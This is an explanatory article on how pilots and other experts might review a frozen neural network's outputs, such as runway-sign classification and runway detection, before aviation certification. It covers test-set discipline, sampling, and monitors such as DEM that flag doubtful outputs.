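# Expert review of neural-network outputs in the certification of machine-learned perception

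## What does it mean to put an expert in the loop before a perception network is approved?

A perception network is a neural network that converts sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of what surrounds a vehicle. Aviation engineers have built such networks to find the runway during an approach, detect other aircraft and read taxiway signs. Before an aircraft may carry one in service, its maker must show a regulator that the system is safe enough for its job. End-of-training review is one proposed part of that demonstration. After training has finished and the network has stopped changing, but before the regulator approves the system, qualified people such as pilots judge whether the network's outputs are right. The value of this review depends on what the reviewers look at and on what the other evidence leaves uncovered.

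### What a sign-reading network computes

A camera on the nose of a taxiing aircraft might photograph several kinds of sign. Red signs mark the points where a crew must hold short of a runway until the controller clears them, and other signs name the taxiway or give directions. A classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of such classes by computing a score for every class and choosing the highest. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, write this as arg max(N(x)) = c, where x is the image as a long list of pixel values, N(x) is the list of scores and c is the position of the largest score. If an image scores 0.90 for "holding position", 0.07 for "direction" and 0.03 for "taxiway name", the output is "holding position" with a confidence of 0.90. The scores rank the classes for this one image, but they don't guarantee that outputs with a score of 0.90 are right nine times in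 ten.

Networks that read signs usually also locate them, by giving the coordinates of a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each sign. The common measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes each measure 100 by 50 pixels, and one is shifted sideways by 20. They share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, which gives 0.67. The developers have to decide whether 0.67 is good enough before a reviewer can mark the box right or wrong. They also set a confidence threshold, below which the system reports no sign. An empty output can be the most dangerous kind, and it gives the reviewer no box to look at.

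The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the value on to the next layer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes early layers of image networks as responding to edges and colours, and later ones to whole features such as wheels or noses. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on labelled images, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times.

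When developers freeze the model, they fix its weights permanently, so the same network processes every new image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this offline learning, as opposed to online learning, in which the weights keep changing during operation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI and will at first approve only models that stay fixed once deployed. Without freezing, a review would be pointless, because the pilots would have judged a network that no longer exists. Even after freezing, engineers usually convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's much smaller computer, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies. If the pilots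 examined outputs from the development computer, the developer still has to show that the version on the aircraft gives the same ones.

### Data sets, and the trouble with the word "validation"

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to determine the network's weights. They use the validation set to choose settings that training leaves open, such as the number of layers, and to pick the best of several candidate networks. They use the held-out test set to measure how the finished model performs on images not used to develop it. These images must be separate because a network with millions of weights can fit the peculiarities of its training images, and a developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the best scorer has also fitted the validation set, though less directly. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification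 of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend that a quality or certification team hide the test set from the developers. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, prefer that an independent party collect the test set, and ask at least for images from separate flights.

The same discipline applies to the reviewers. Suppose pilots review the test outputs and notice that the network confuses two signs in fog. The developers retrain it and measure the new version on the same images. The score goes up, but part of the gain may come from adapting to those particular images. The images are now validation data, even if they are still labelled as test data, and a second review needs new ones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, makes the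 general point that developers may evaluate several models on one test set only under careful control, or they lose the statistical guarantee the set was meant to provide.

"Validation" has other meanings, which causes confusion in aviation. Machine-learning engineers use it for the tuning just described. Aircraft systems engineers use it for checking that the requirements are the right ones, and "verification" for checking that the product meets them. In everyday speech it can also mean that an expert has looked at the outputs and found them acceptable. Even specialists mix up the terms. Cima and colleagues call the step in which a trained model is evaluated on the test set "learning process validation" in their text and "learning process verification" in their diagram.

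When an expert reviews a network's outputs at the end of training, the review can also reveal faults in the requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) specified images of signs between 10 and 16 metres away. At a taxi speed of 20 knots, an aircraft covers 16 metres in about a second and a half. A pilot might well object that this is too late for a useful warning, even if every output were correct.

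### Assurance, levels and operating conditions

Assurance is the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system meets its requirements. For airborne software the main standard is DO-178C. The rigour it requires depends on a design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Because the level depends on the consequences of failure, the same network can have different levels in different uses. The sign reader of Dmitriev and colleagues is level D when it only informs a pilot, C when it triggers warnings or automatic braking, and B or A when it helps an aircraft to taxi by itself. Stricter levels also have lower tolerable failure rates. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect a runway is a level C failure with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches, while losing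 the aircraft's heading is level A, with a limit of one in a billion.

EASA has extended the older idea of assurance to cover data, training and the trained model, and calls the result learning assurance. No industry standard is finished yet. The joint standard, ED-324, is still a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, according to the EUROCAE working group's page, *WG 114*.

All of this evidence holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. The published sign reader's data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day from dawn to dusk, but not night. If a reviewer finds an error on a night-time image, the network has not violated its requirements, though the finding may be a reason to question the domain. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a case that fits every listed condition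 but that a better description of the domain would have excluded. A sign half buried by a snowplough might be an example. Experienced pilots seem well placed to notice such cases, which could help developers define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that developers have little guidance on how to do this.

### Why checking the code is not enough

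Conventional avionics software is approved largely on the basis of its documentation. Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and every line back to a requirement, to ensure that no code is missing or unnecessary. For example, if an alarm must sound when the aircraft passes a holding position without clearance, an inspector can find the comparison in the code that triggers it.

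Suppose a network is required to recognise a holding-position sign in fog. Its code multiplies and adds, and would be much the same if the network sorted photographs of cats. The weights enable it to recognise signs, but nobody can point to the ones that deal with fog. Durand and colleagues give several reasons: a model may hold millions of parameters, different parameters matter for different images, their values come from example data instead of from physics or a written requirement, and the intermediate layers compute quantities that correspond to nothing an engineer specified. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that developers cannot meet the standard's tracing objectives for a network, although those objectives do not apply to level D software.

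Code coverage has a related problem. Testers of conventional software record which statements and branches their tests have exercised. A branch that no test reaches suggests that either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that misbehaves for a single input value. Random testing would almost never hit that value, but a coverage report would show the untested branch. A network has hardly any branches, and every image passes through the same operations. For most of the systems they examined, one randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code, so a tester could report full coverage after trying a single image.

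Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. They count a neuron as covered if a test drives its output above a threshold. By this measure, the single input that exercised all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that every input exercises all neurons to some degree, which is compatible with this result because every neuron computes something for every image, but few produce a large value. Neuron coverage is a finer measure than code coverage, but it has not become an accepted replacement. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites researchers who doubted that raising neuron coverage was a meaningful goal and who found fewer test inputs when they took it into account.

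Engineers are left to study the network's behaviour. Gariel and colleagues point out that engineers can model a radar from its physics, but must train a camera network, run it on many images and analyse the results statistically. Durand and colleagues take this approach furthest. They choose not to examine the network's internal workings at all, because they hold that certification concerns how the whole system performs. The assessment then depends on the images, which must represent real operating conditions, and on whoever decides what the right answer is.

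An example from *DeepXplore* shows why human review might help. A driving network correctly steered left on one image of a bend, but on a slightly darker version of the same image it steered right, into the guardrail. Nobody could have found this error by reading the code, but any driver who saw the output would have known it was wrong. Pei and colleagues wanted to avoid human checking because it is expensive and hard even for experts, so they compared several networks and looked for disagreements. A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong but doesn't show which one, and networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

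If every test image already has a reference label, meaning the answer that counts as correct, a computer can count the network's errors without pilots. But comparing outputs with labels cannot show whether a label is itself wrong, what a given error would mean on a taxiway, or whether an image shows a condition that nobody thought to list in the ODD. Pilots might be able to judge all three, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do so reliably.

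### Review before approval and supervision in flight

The phrase "human in the loop" usually refers to the person who works with a system while it runs. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, classifies aviation AI by that person's role: at level 1 the system assists people, at level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no intervention in real time. This classification does not cover an expert who examines the network before its first flight.

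Pilots and reviewers also work under different conditions. A pilot on the taxiway sees the actual sign through the window, knows the clearance and has seconds to react. A reviewer sees a still image and knows the clearance only if somebody supplies it, but can take a minute or ask a colleague. The pilot can catch one error on one aircraft, while a reviewer who spots a pattern of errors can keep a faulty network off every aircraft. The reviewer can't help once the system is in service.

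Each role also affects a different part of the safety argument. The sign reader's lowest variant is rated DAL D because the pilot keeps watching and has full control, so a failure has only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the same reasoning for a network that Collins Aerospace built to suggest cruising altitudes. A review before approval doesn't change the sign reader's rating, because a misread sign does the same harm however many pilots inspected the network beforehand. The review can change the level of confidence that misreadings are rare.

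Some methods could support expert review either during operation or at the end of training. Katz and colleagues make many slightly altered copies of each incoming image and count how many receive the same class as the original. If too few do, the system flags the output for a human expert. They designed this check to run during operation, so the expert is part of the running system. A developer could also apply it to stored test images at the end of training and pass the flagged outputs to reviewers.

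A review also covers only the version of the network whose outputs the pilots saw. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) describes a life cycle in which developers retrain a deployed model when its performance departs from what they expected, and each new version needs to be evaluated again.

### A case with 10,000 images

Suppose a company has trained and frozen a runway-sign classifier. It has 10,000 test images that were not used in training or tuning, each with one sign and one reference label, and the network has produced a class, a confidence score and a bounding box for every image. If the network gets 99% of the classes right, 100 of its answers are wrong; at 99.9%, ten are wrong. A pilot who spends ten seconds on each output needs almost 28 hours to review them all. One person could do that over a week but could hardly stay attentive throughout, and the total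 time triples if three pilots judge every image.

Ten thousand test images also cover an operational design domain thinly. The data requirements of Dmitriev and colleagues combine three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, or fewer than eight images each if the company spreads its test set evenly. Some combinations, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter. But a network that failed completely in only one important combination would still score about 99.92% if it made no other errors.

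## At what point do pilots check the outputs, and what do they do?

The company with 10,000 test images could have brought in pilots long before the test. Pilots can help write the label definitions and the operational design domain, label images, correct the model between rounds of training, review the frozen model's outputs, or judge the complete system in a simulator or in flight. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assuring a neural network in practice often amounts to measuring it on held-out data. Before that measurement, somebody has already decided what the images should show and what counts as an error, so the earlier stages matter even to a company that plans a review only at the end.

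### From the first requirements to the first flight

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, describe the early work for a network that finds the runway during a landing. Experts who know the operation required the system to work when the aircraft is between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles from its aiming point, at most 4 degrees to either side of the centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The team then narrowed the domain several times. They excluded approaches to two runways at once, because their detector would have difficulty choosing between parallel runways. They also limited the domain to clear daylight, because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic nights, and lifted this limit when they added a second generator. There is no network to check at this stage, but a pilot can point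 out that crews most need a landing aid in bad weather and at night, when a system limited to clear daylight would help least.

The team also had domain experts sort visual features by how much they should matter. The runway's four-sided shape, its clear edge and its main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may support a detection, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. The experts can list features that rule out a runway only after the network has made some mistakes. If it mistakes a highway for a runway, for example, they can add cars and a central divider to the list.

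A dataset can contain images that fall outside even a well-defined domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the same runway dataset, about 64%, lie inside the landing limits. If the aircraft's position is recorded for each image, the company can check this without a pilot. It should do so before the review, or its pilots may spend hours on cases that the system never has to handle.

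Labelling runway images mostly involves tracing outlines. Durand and colleagues sent their images to outside firms, gave the annotators precise instructions and checked a random sample of each batch. For synthetic images, software can calculate where the runway's corners fall. Hiring pilots to draw boxes would be expensive, but they could settle cases that the instructions leave open. On some runways, for instance, the landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement, so a labeller who marks the start of the pavement as the start of the runway has marked a place where aircraft are not supposed to touch down.

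Between rounds of training, people look at the model's failures to find out what to fix. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel did this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a companion study of the runway-sign reader, when the network scored worse on the test images than on the validation images. They found two common causes: too few training images for some conditions, and imprecise reference boxes caused by errors in the simulator set-up. The paper mentions no pilots at this stage, and an engineer is probably more likely than a pilot to find a simulator fault.

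Flight tests come at the end of the process. In March 2021 the company Daedalean flew a landing system in Florida with FAA researchers present, making eighteen approaches over two flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system performed well and that the team understood its failures. A flight can reveal problems that don't show in still images, such as guidance that jumps from one frame to the next or a warning that comes too late for the crew to use. But it is a poor way to count rare errors, because a system that failed on 15% of approaches would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing eighteen without a failure. In a simulator, the test team can produce snow or a blocked taxiway on demand, but the network then sees rendered images instead of real ones.

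A review of the frozen model can cover far more situations than a flight test, and the people judging the errors know what those errors would mean on an airfield.

### A review, step by step

Published test programmes contain most of the pieces of such a review, but a company would have to put them together itself.

The first step would be to freeze the weights and everything else that affects the output, including the program that shrinks the image and the confidence threshold. Durand and colleagues discard detections with a confidence below 0.7. If they lowered this threshold to 0.6 after a review, the system would report more runways and probably more false alarms, even with the same weights. They protect their image files with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file is edited. A hash of the model can likewise show which version the pilots reviewed.

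The company then writes down what counts as a right answer, before anyone has seen the outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues counted a sign as correctly detected if the class matched and the box overlapped the reference box by more than 50%, and they required a precision of at least 95%. For signs in poor light, which lay outside the required conditions, they accepted either a correct detection or none. *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (Lyon, 2022), a proposal for the US Navy, requires much closer overlap, an intersection over union of 0.95, from a network that finds the basket at the end of a refuelling hose so that an uncrewed aircraft can steer its probe into it. The limits can also depend on the danger. Gariel and colleagues would tolerate weaker performance in rare and less dangerous situations, but want proof that a network for spotting other aircraft works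 well when one is very close.

The next step is to choose which outputs the pilots will review. These may be a random sample or outputs flagged by an automatic check, such as the one by Katz and colleagues, and the choice limits what the review can prove.

The pilots should see each image as the network received it. Balduzzi and colleagues note that their camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures looked darker than the scene did to human eyes. The sign reader in the companion study uses images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which a sign may be only 10 pixels high. A pilot who judges the original photograph may blame the network for missing a sign that nobody could have read at that size. Learning that the sign was unreadable would still be useful, but that finding concerns the camera and the image size. It makes sense to show the small image first, then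 the full photograph with the airport chart and the taxi clearance, and to record an answer for each.

Each pilot works alone and notes what the image shows, how certain they are, and anything unusual about the scene. "Cannot tell" has to be an acceptable answer. In a blind review, the pilots do this before they see the network's output, so that they don't simply agree with it.

Software can then compare the pilot's answer with the network's output and the reference label. If the pilot and the label agree against the network, the network has probably made a mistake. If the pilot and the network agree against the label, the label is suspect. If the pilot disagrees with both and they match each other, the pilot may have found a problem that automatic scoring can't detect, because it counts an output that matches the label as correct. When pilots disagree with each other, the case goes to adjudication,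 where they explain their reasons and vote again. Someone records the result together with the original votes.

Once the pilots have agreed on which outputs are wrong, they grade the errors by their effect on a flight. Lyon lists six types of error: a wrong class, a badly placed box, both at once, a second box on the same object, background taken for an object, and a missed object. The type of error doesn't establish how dangerous it is. If the sign reader reports a holding-position sign where there is none, a system that only reads signs aloud will distract the crew, while a system that brakes automatically may stop the aircraft on a busy taxiway. With either system, missing a real holding-position sign could let the aircraft roll onto an active runway, although a crew watching the signs has a good chance of preventing it. The pilots therefore need to know which use the company is seeking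 approval for.

The response to an error depends on its cause. A wrong label needs correcting, whether this raises or lowers the score. If the network fails in a condition with few training images, the developers can add data and retrain it, or restrict the conditions in which it is used. In an example from Durand and colleagues, their runway detector had an estimated failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. They had deliberately stopped the calculation early to show what a failed test looks like. One remedy was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. At an approach speed of 90 knots this leaves 80 seconds, and a pilot could say whether that is enough. If a network meets its requirement but recognises signs too late to be useful, the requirement has to change. If serious errors have no pattern, so that no restriction would exclude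 them, the company should reject the model.

### What a pilot adds

Pilots know which signs a crew relies on at a given point and which mistakes the crew would notice in time. This knowledge matters most in grading errors and questioning requirements. It matters less in deciding whether a clearly visible sign is red or yellow, which a labeller can do. Engineers are better placed than pilots to work out why the network failed.

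Reviewers should also be independent of the developers. A developer wants the model to pass and, after months of working with it, may no longer notice when an output is strange. The same can happen to a pilot who has helped to correct the model between training rounds. Durand and colleagues put the certification team in charge of the hidden test set. The team runs the model itself and returns only the results. It might work with Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers whom the FAA authorises to approve certain design data on its behalf.

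Independent reviewers who know nothing about the system may misunderstand what it is for. Lyon proposes that a team of about ten people join the contractor early in development, including developmental and operational testers and specialists from the Navy's air warfare training centre. Lyon expects the team's experience to save time when the contractor later hands the trained network to government testers. A company could have both independence and knowledge of the system by letting one group of pilots help with the requirements and asking others to judge the outputs.

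There appears to be no published study in which pilots reviewed a perception network's outputs before approval, though manufacturers may have done so privately. Lyon's framework, a plan without results, includes a simulator phase, laboratory tests and flights. Lyon suggests running the network in the background while human pilots refuel as usual. Nobody can label video in real time, so the testers would comment during the flight and label the recordings afterwards. Lyon also considers qualifying a network as the Navy qualifies a pilot, for example by requiring a set number of successful carrier landings, but sees little value in this for recognising objects, because an instructor would ideally expect a student to identify the key objects every time.

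Parry, Costello and colleagues went further with the same refuelling task by breaking the evaluation down into measurable data elements. They demonstrated their framework on data from the US Naval Academy, using a model trained by the company Roboflow. The lead author graduated from the US Naval Test Pilot School, but the paper's abstract does not mention pilots reviewing outputs. The case for using pilots therefore rests on their knowledge of flying, and how well they apply it to thousands of still images has not been tested.

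### An expert panel on ImageNet

Evidence on how expert review works has to come from outside aviation. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers long used as the standard test for image classifiers. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake that a leading model still made on 20,000 ImageNet images for which an earlier team had allowed more than one correct label. The model scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes.

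The five authors served as the panel. Their review tool displayed the image, the model's prediction and its score, the accepted labels, and any labels that the earlier team had rejected. All five judged the 221 predictions that nobody had reviewed before. When they disagreed about an image, they discussed it, let the minority make its case, and then took a majority vote, marking ties as "unclear". In 140 of the 221 cases, they found that the model was right or the reference label was wrong. They then re-examined the other apparent mistakes and sometimes overturned the earlier team's decisions. Overall, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were not clear errors, and the corrected score was 97.9%.

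Discussion changed the outcome in a fair number of cases, because one panellist had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one image, the model had predicted a taxi, although the car had no obvious taxi markings apart from its yellow colour. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city and found pictures of the same kind of taxi there. A vote without discussion could have discarded such evidence, which is a good reason to let pilots talk before they settle a disputed output.

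The panel classed about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. Pilots would need a different scale. Mistaking a holding-position sign for an advertisement is a more obvious error than confusing taxiway B with taxiway D, but the second error may do more harm if the crew is already stopping.

The method also favours the network. The panel reviewed only cases in which the model and the label differed, so its corrections could only raise the score. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody looked at an image if the model and the label were wrong in the same way. The panellists could see the prediction while judging it, and they were not experts on animal species, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. The figure of 298 out of 676 does not apply to airports either. The boundary between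 dough and a bagel is vague, but airport signs follow an official standard, so pilots should disagree less about what a sign is.

The result did hold up on a second model, where 92 of 198 new predictions were correct or had problematic labels. The panel published its judgements and a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. One newer model already got 42 of them right. Image models have improved a lot since 2022, so these counts are out of date. An aircraft company would still benefit from keeping a list of serious errors and running every new version of its model on it, as long as it doesn't treat the result as independent test evidence.

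### Why a corrected network needs new test images

Once the pilots' findings have guided a correction, the images they reviewed count as validation data. Testing the network on these images again is most misleading if the developers have added the failed ones to the training set. The retrained network may memorise them and pass, even if it is as unreliable as before on images it has never seen.

Choosing the version with the best test score also inflates the result. A network that is right 99% of the time averages 100 errors on 10,000 images, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about ten. If the developers test 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best one will make about 81 errors. They would report an accuracy of 99.2%, but its accuracy on new images would be about 99%. Versions of the same network tend to fail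 on the same images, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example.

The companion study of the sign reader shows how easily this happens. Dmitriev and colleagues retrained and retested their network several times, increasing the number of synthetic images from 100 to 500, and stopped when it reached the required precision. It then scored above 99% on the combined synthetic and real test images. This achieved their aim of demonstrating the workflow, but it is weaker evidence of how the network would perform at new airports than a single test on previously unused images would have been. After the test, they also trained the network further on their 50 or so real images, so those images could not provide an independent test of the next version.

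A protected test set reduces the problem. Durand and colleagues propose letting developers learn the general characteristics of the failures, such as the distance at which the detector starts to miss runways, but not train on the failed images. Even a general description reveals some information, so after many rounds the developers could still end up fitting the detector to the set. When deciding on approval, it is safest to test the final version once on images that played no part in correcting it. Gariel and colleagues expect companies to keep collecting data for both training and testing as they discover weaknesses.

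Keeping the training and certification sets separate takes some checking. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were exact copies of training images, and that others came from the same photo shoot as a training image. The equivalent in aviation is having two video frames from one landing in different sets. Durand and colleagues avoid this by never dividing a landing sequence between the training and certification sets. The 3,488 images in their certification set come from only nine flights.

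### The 10,000 images after the review

Suppose the runway-sign classifier is meant to warn crews, and its answers match the reference labels on 9,900 of the 10,000 images. The company gives three independent pilots the 100 mismatches and 500 randomly chosen matches, shuffled together so that the pilots can't tell which are which. At 20 seconds an image, each pilot needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. After adjudication, the 100 mismatches might look like this:

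| Finding | Outputs | Operational effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong and the network is right | 30 | None | Correct the label |
| Nobody can read the sign | 10 | Depends on how often this happens in service | Report separately and check the camera |
| The network confuses direction signs with taxiway-name signs | 45 | Minor while the crew can see the sign | Add training data |
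| The network reports a holding-position sign where there is another sign | 12 | A false warning | Add training data and set a limit on false warnings |
| The network reads a holding-position sign as a direction sign | 3 | A missing warning before a runway | Investigate before going any further |

If the company corrects the labels and leaves out the ten unreadable images, the network is right on 9,930 of 9,990, or 99.4%. But suppose the pilots also find two images among the 500 matches for which the label and the network are both wrong. At that rate, about 40 of all 9,900 matches would be wrong, which brings the accuracy back down to 99.0%. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but a company that reviewed only the mismatches would have missed these errors.

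The three misread holding-position signs matter more than the overall score. Suppose all three were partly covered in snow and the test set contained 60 such signs, so that the network failed on 5% of them. If the company retrains the network on more snow images, the new network needs a new test set. If it instead excludes snow from the operational design domain, it can keep the frozen network, but it has chosen the restriction after seeing the results. If the failures had another cause, such as low sun, the remaining images would make the network look safer than it is. The company should therefore test the frozen network on new images from the narrower domain too.

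It could have sealed 5,000 of the images before the review began. That would have kept an untouched set for the corrected version, provided that the two halves came from separate flights. But the half left for the pilots would have contained only about 30 holding-position signs in snow. With a true error rate of 5%, the network would have had roughly a one in five chance of reading all 30 correctly, and the pilots would then have had no reason to suspect a problem with snow.

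## Which outputs should experts examine, and how much can the sample prove?

The company with 10,000 test images has to decide which outputs its pilots will examine. It could draw outputs at random, draw a fixed number from each operating condition, or use an automatic check to select doubtful ones. The company needs to find errors and estimate how common they are, but a sample that turns up many errors is usually a poor guide to their frequency.

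### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample every output has the same chance of selection, so on average the sample has the same error rate as the whole set. Nobody needs to know in advance where the network is weak. But the pilots see few errors. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of them. From five errors in 500, the pilots can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is between 0.3% and 2.3%.

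Random samples also tend to leave out rare conditions. The published sign reader's data requirements produced 1,296 combinations of conditions, with fewer than eight test images for each. A random sample of 500 images has about a two in three chance of missing a given combination entirely.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the images into groups, such as kinds of weather, and drawing a set number from each. Suppose 9,000 of the images show clear weather and 1,000 show snow, and the pilots review 250 of each. They find one error in clear weather and ten in snow, so the error rates are 0.4% and 4%. Pooling the samples gives 11 errors in 500, or 2.2%, which is too high because snow makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the test set. Weighting each rate by its share of the test set gives 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.76%. If aircraft taxi in snow only 2% of the time, the expected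 error rate in service is 0.47%.

Durand and colleagues want the operational design domain to state how often each condition is expected to occur. They would include rare cases in the test set but weight them by their likelihood in operation. A company that doesn't know how often its customers taxi in snow can only guess at the weights, and would do better to report the rates with and without snow separately. Even if the weights were known, an airline in northern Norway would want the rate for snow.

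Durand and colleagues used earlier results to choose where to test their runway detector next. Their algorithm, Bayesian safety validation, runs the detector at a few combinations of distance and approach angle and fits a simple statistical model to the successes and failures. It uses the model to choose the next combination, so the tests concentrate near the boundary where the detector starts to fail. It then estimates the probability of failure, taking into account how often an aircraft would be in the conditions where the detector fails. The method needs a simulator that can produce an image for any combination, so it doesn't suit a fixed set of photographs. But the images near the boundary would be good ones to show to pilots.

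### How DEM flags an output

Two images taken in the same weather at the same distance can still differ greatly in how hard they are for the network. Katz and colleagues developed DEM (DNN Enable Monitor) to judge outputs one at a time and detect adversarial inputs, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. The idea is that small random changes to the image should be more likely to change an answer caused by such tampering than a correct one.

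DEM first classifies the original image x. It then makes k copies, changing the pixels of each by random amounts no larger than a limit called ε, and classifies every copy. It counts the "hits", h, which are the copies that receive the same class as x. If h is above a threshold T, DEM accepts the output. Otherwise it flags the output for a human expert. Katz and colleagues used 1,000 copies, because fewer gave worse results and more made little difference. If T were 900, DEM would accept the output for a sign that kept its class in 962 copies, but would flag the output for one that kept its class in only 610.

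The method depends on choosing ε and T well. If ε is too small, even a wrong answer survives all the changes, and if it is too large, correct answers change as well. Katz and colleagues therefore calibrate DEM on two sets of images: genuine ones that the network classifies correctly, and adversarial versions made with a standard attack. They try 150 values of ε, from 0.1% to 15% of the pixel range, together with every possible threshold. For each pair they calculate

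score = w × r_g + (1 − w) × r_a,

where r_g is the share of genuine images that DEM accepts, r_a is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and w sets their relative importance. They keep the pair with the highest score. With w at 0.3, a percentage point of missed adversarial images costs more than twice as much as a percentage point of false alarms. They repeat the calibration for each class, because some classes are naturally less stable than others.

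A second version of DEM has two thresholds. It accepts outputs with many hits, rejects those with few as adversarial, and sends only the "unknown" cases in between to the expert. The user sets the minimum precision for the accepted and rejected groups, and the algorithm looks for thresholds that leave as few unknowns as possible.

Katz and colleagues tested DEM with two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The networks classified 88% and 84% of images correctly. On the more accurate network, the single-threshold version of DEM flagged between 88% and 99% of adversarial images, depending on the class. Another method, LID, which examines the values of the network's neurons, flagged 43% to 57%. But DEM raised more false alarms. It accepted 99% of genuine frogs but only 51% of genuine cats, while LID accepted 74% to 84% of genuine images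 in every class.

With the ten classes pooled, DEM flagged about 93% of the adversarial images and 26% of the genuine ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 outputs from the runway-sign classifier, 100 of them errors, it would flag about 93 of the errors and 2,600 correct outputs, so only one flagged output in 29 would be an error. Katz and colleagues report much higher precision for inputs marked as adversarial (73% to 100% in the two-threshold version), but their formula gives genuine and adversarial images equal weight, as if half of all inputs were adversarial. Even with this many false flags, a pilot who took ten seconds per image could review the flagged outputs in seven and a half hours, compared with almost 28 hours for the whole set.

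DEM might not catch those 93 errors. Before their experiment, Katz and colleagues removed every image that the network naturally misclassified, so they did not test DEM on the ordinary mistakes that pilots would be looking for. Their attack changed no pixel by more than 0.5%, which probably left many adversarial images just across the border between two classes, where a random change can easily push them back. An image that the network misclassifies because of snow or glare may be far from any border.

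Katz and colleagues want the expert to work during operation, where DEM needs less than 0.003 seconds per image. They hope that the expert will have less to do because most outputs pass automatically. With a 26% false-alarm rate, though, DEM would raise two or three false alarms every second if a camera delivered ten images a second, and no pilot could deal with that while taxiing. At the end of training, the same rate would mean about a day of reviewing. DEM may therefore suit end-of-training review better than its intended use, although nobody appears to have tried it there. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace certification standards.

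### Flagging by predicted uncertainty

Developers can train a network that predicts positions, such as the corners of a runway, to estimate its own error. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) do this by adding layers to a frozen network. The new layers predict an ellipse around each point that should contain the true position 95% of the time. The original layers produce the same positions as before, so earlier test results for those positions still apply.

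Klushyn and colleagues, most of whom work for Airbus or its subsidiary Acubed, apply the method to runway corners but ran their benchmark tests on photographs of people, where the points are body parts such as shoulders and knees. They ranked the points by predicted uncertainty and measured how well the ranking separated accurate points from inaccurate ones. The smaller of two versions of one model scored 0.935, compared with 0.791 for a random order. Ranking the points by the model's existing visibility score gave 0.913, so the gain from the new layers was modest. When the team discarded the most uncertain 16% or 17% of points, the quality of the remaining predictions improved, most clearly for knees and ankles, where the model often confused left and right. A company could send such points to its reviewers instead of discarding them.

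In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) combine predicted uncertainty with geometry. Their network locates the four corners of a runway and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, typically about one pixel. They found these standard deviations slightly too small and suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also warn that such a network may be badly wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar kinds of images, so they add a check adapted from satellite navigation.

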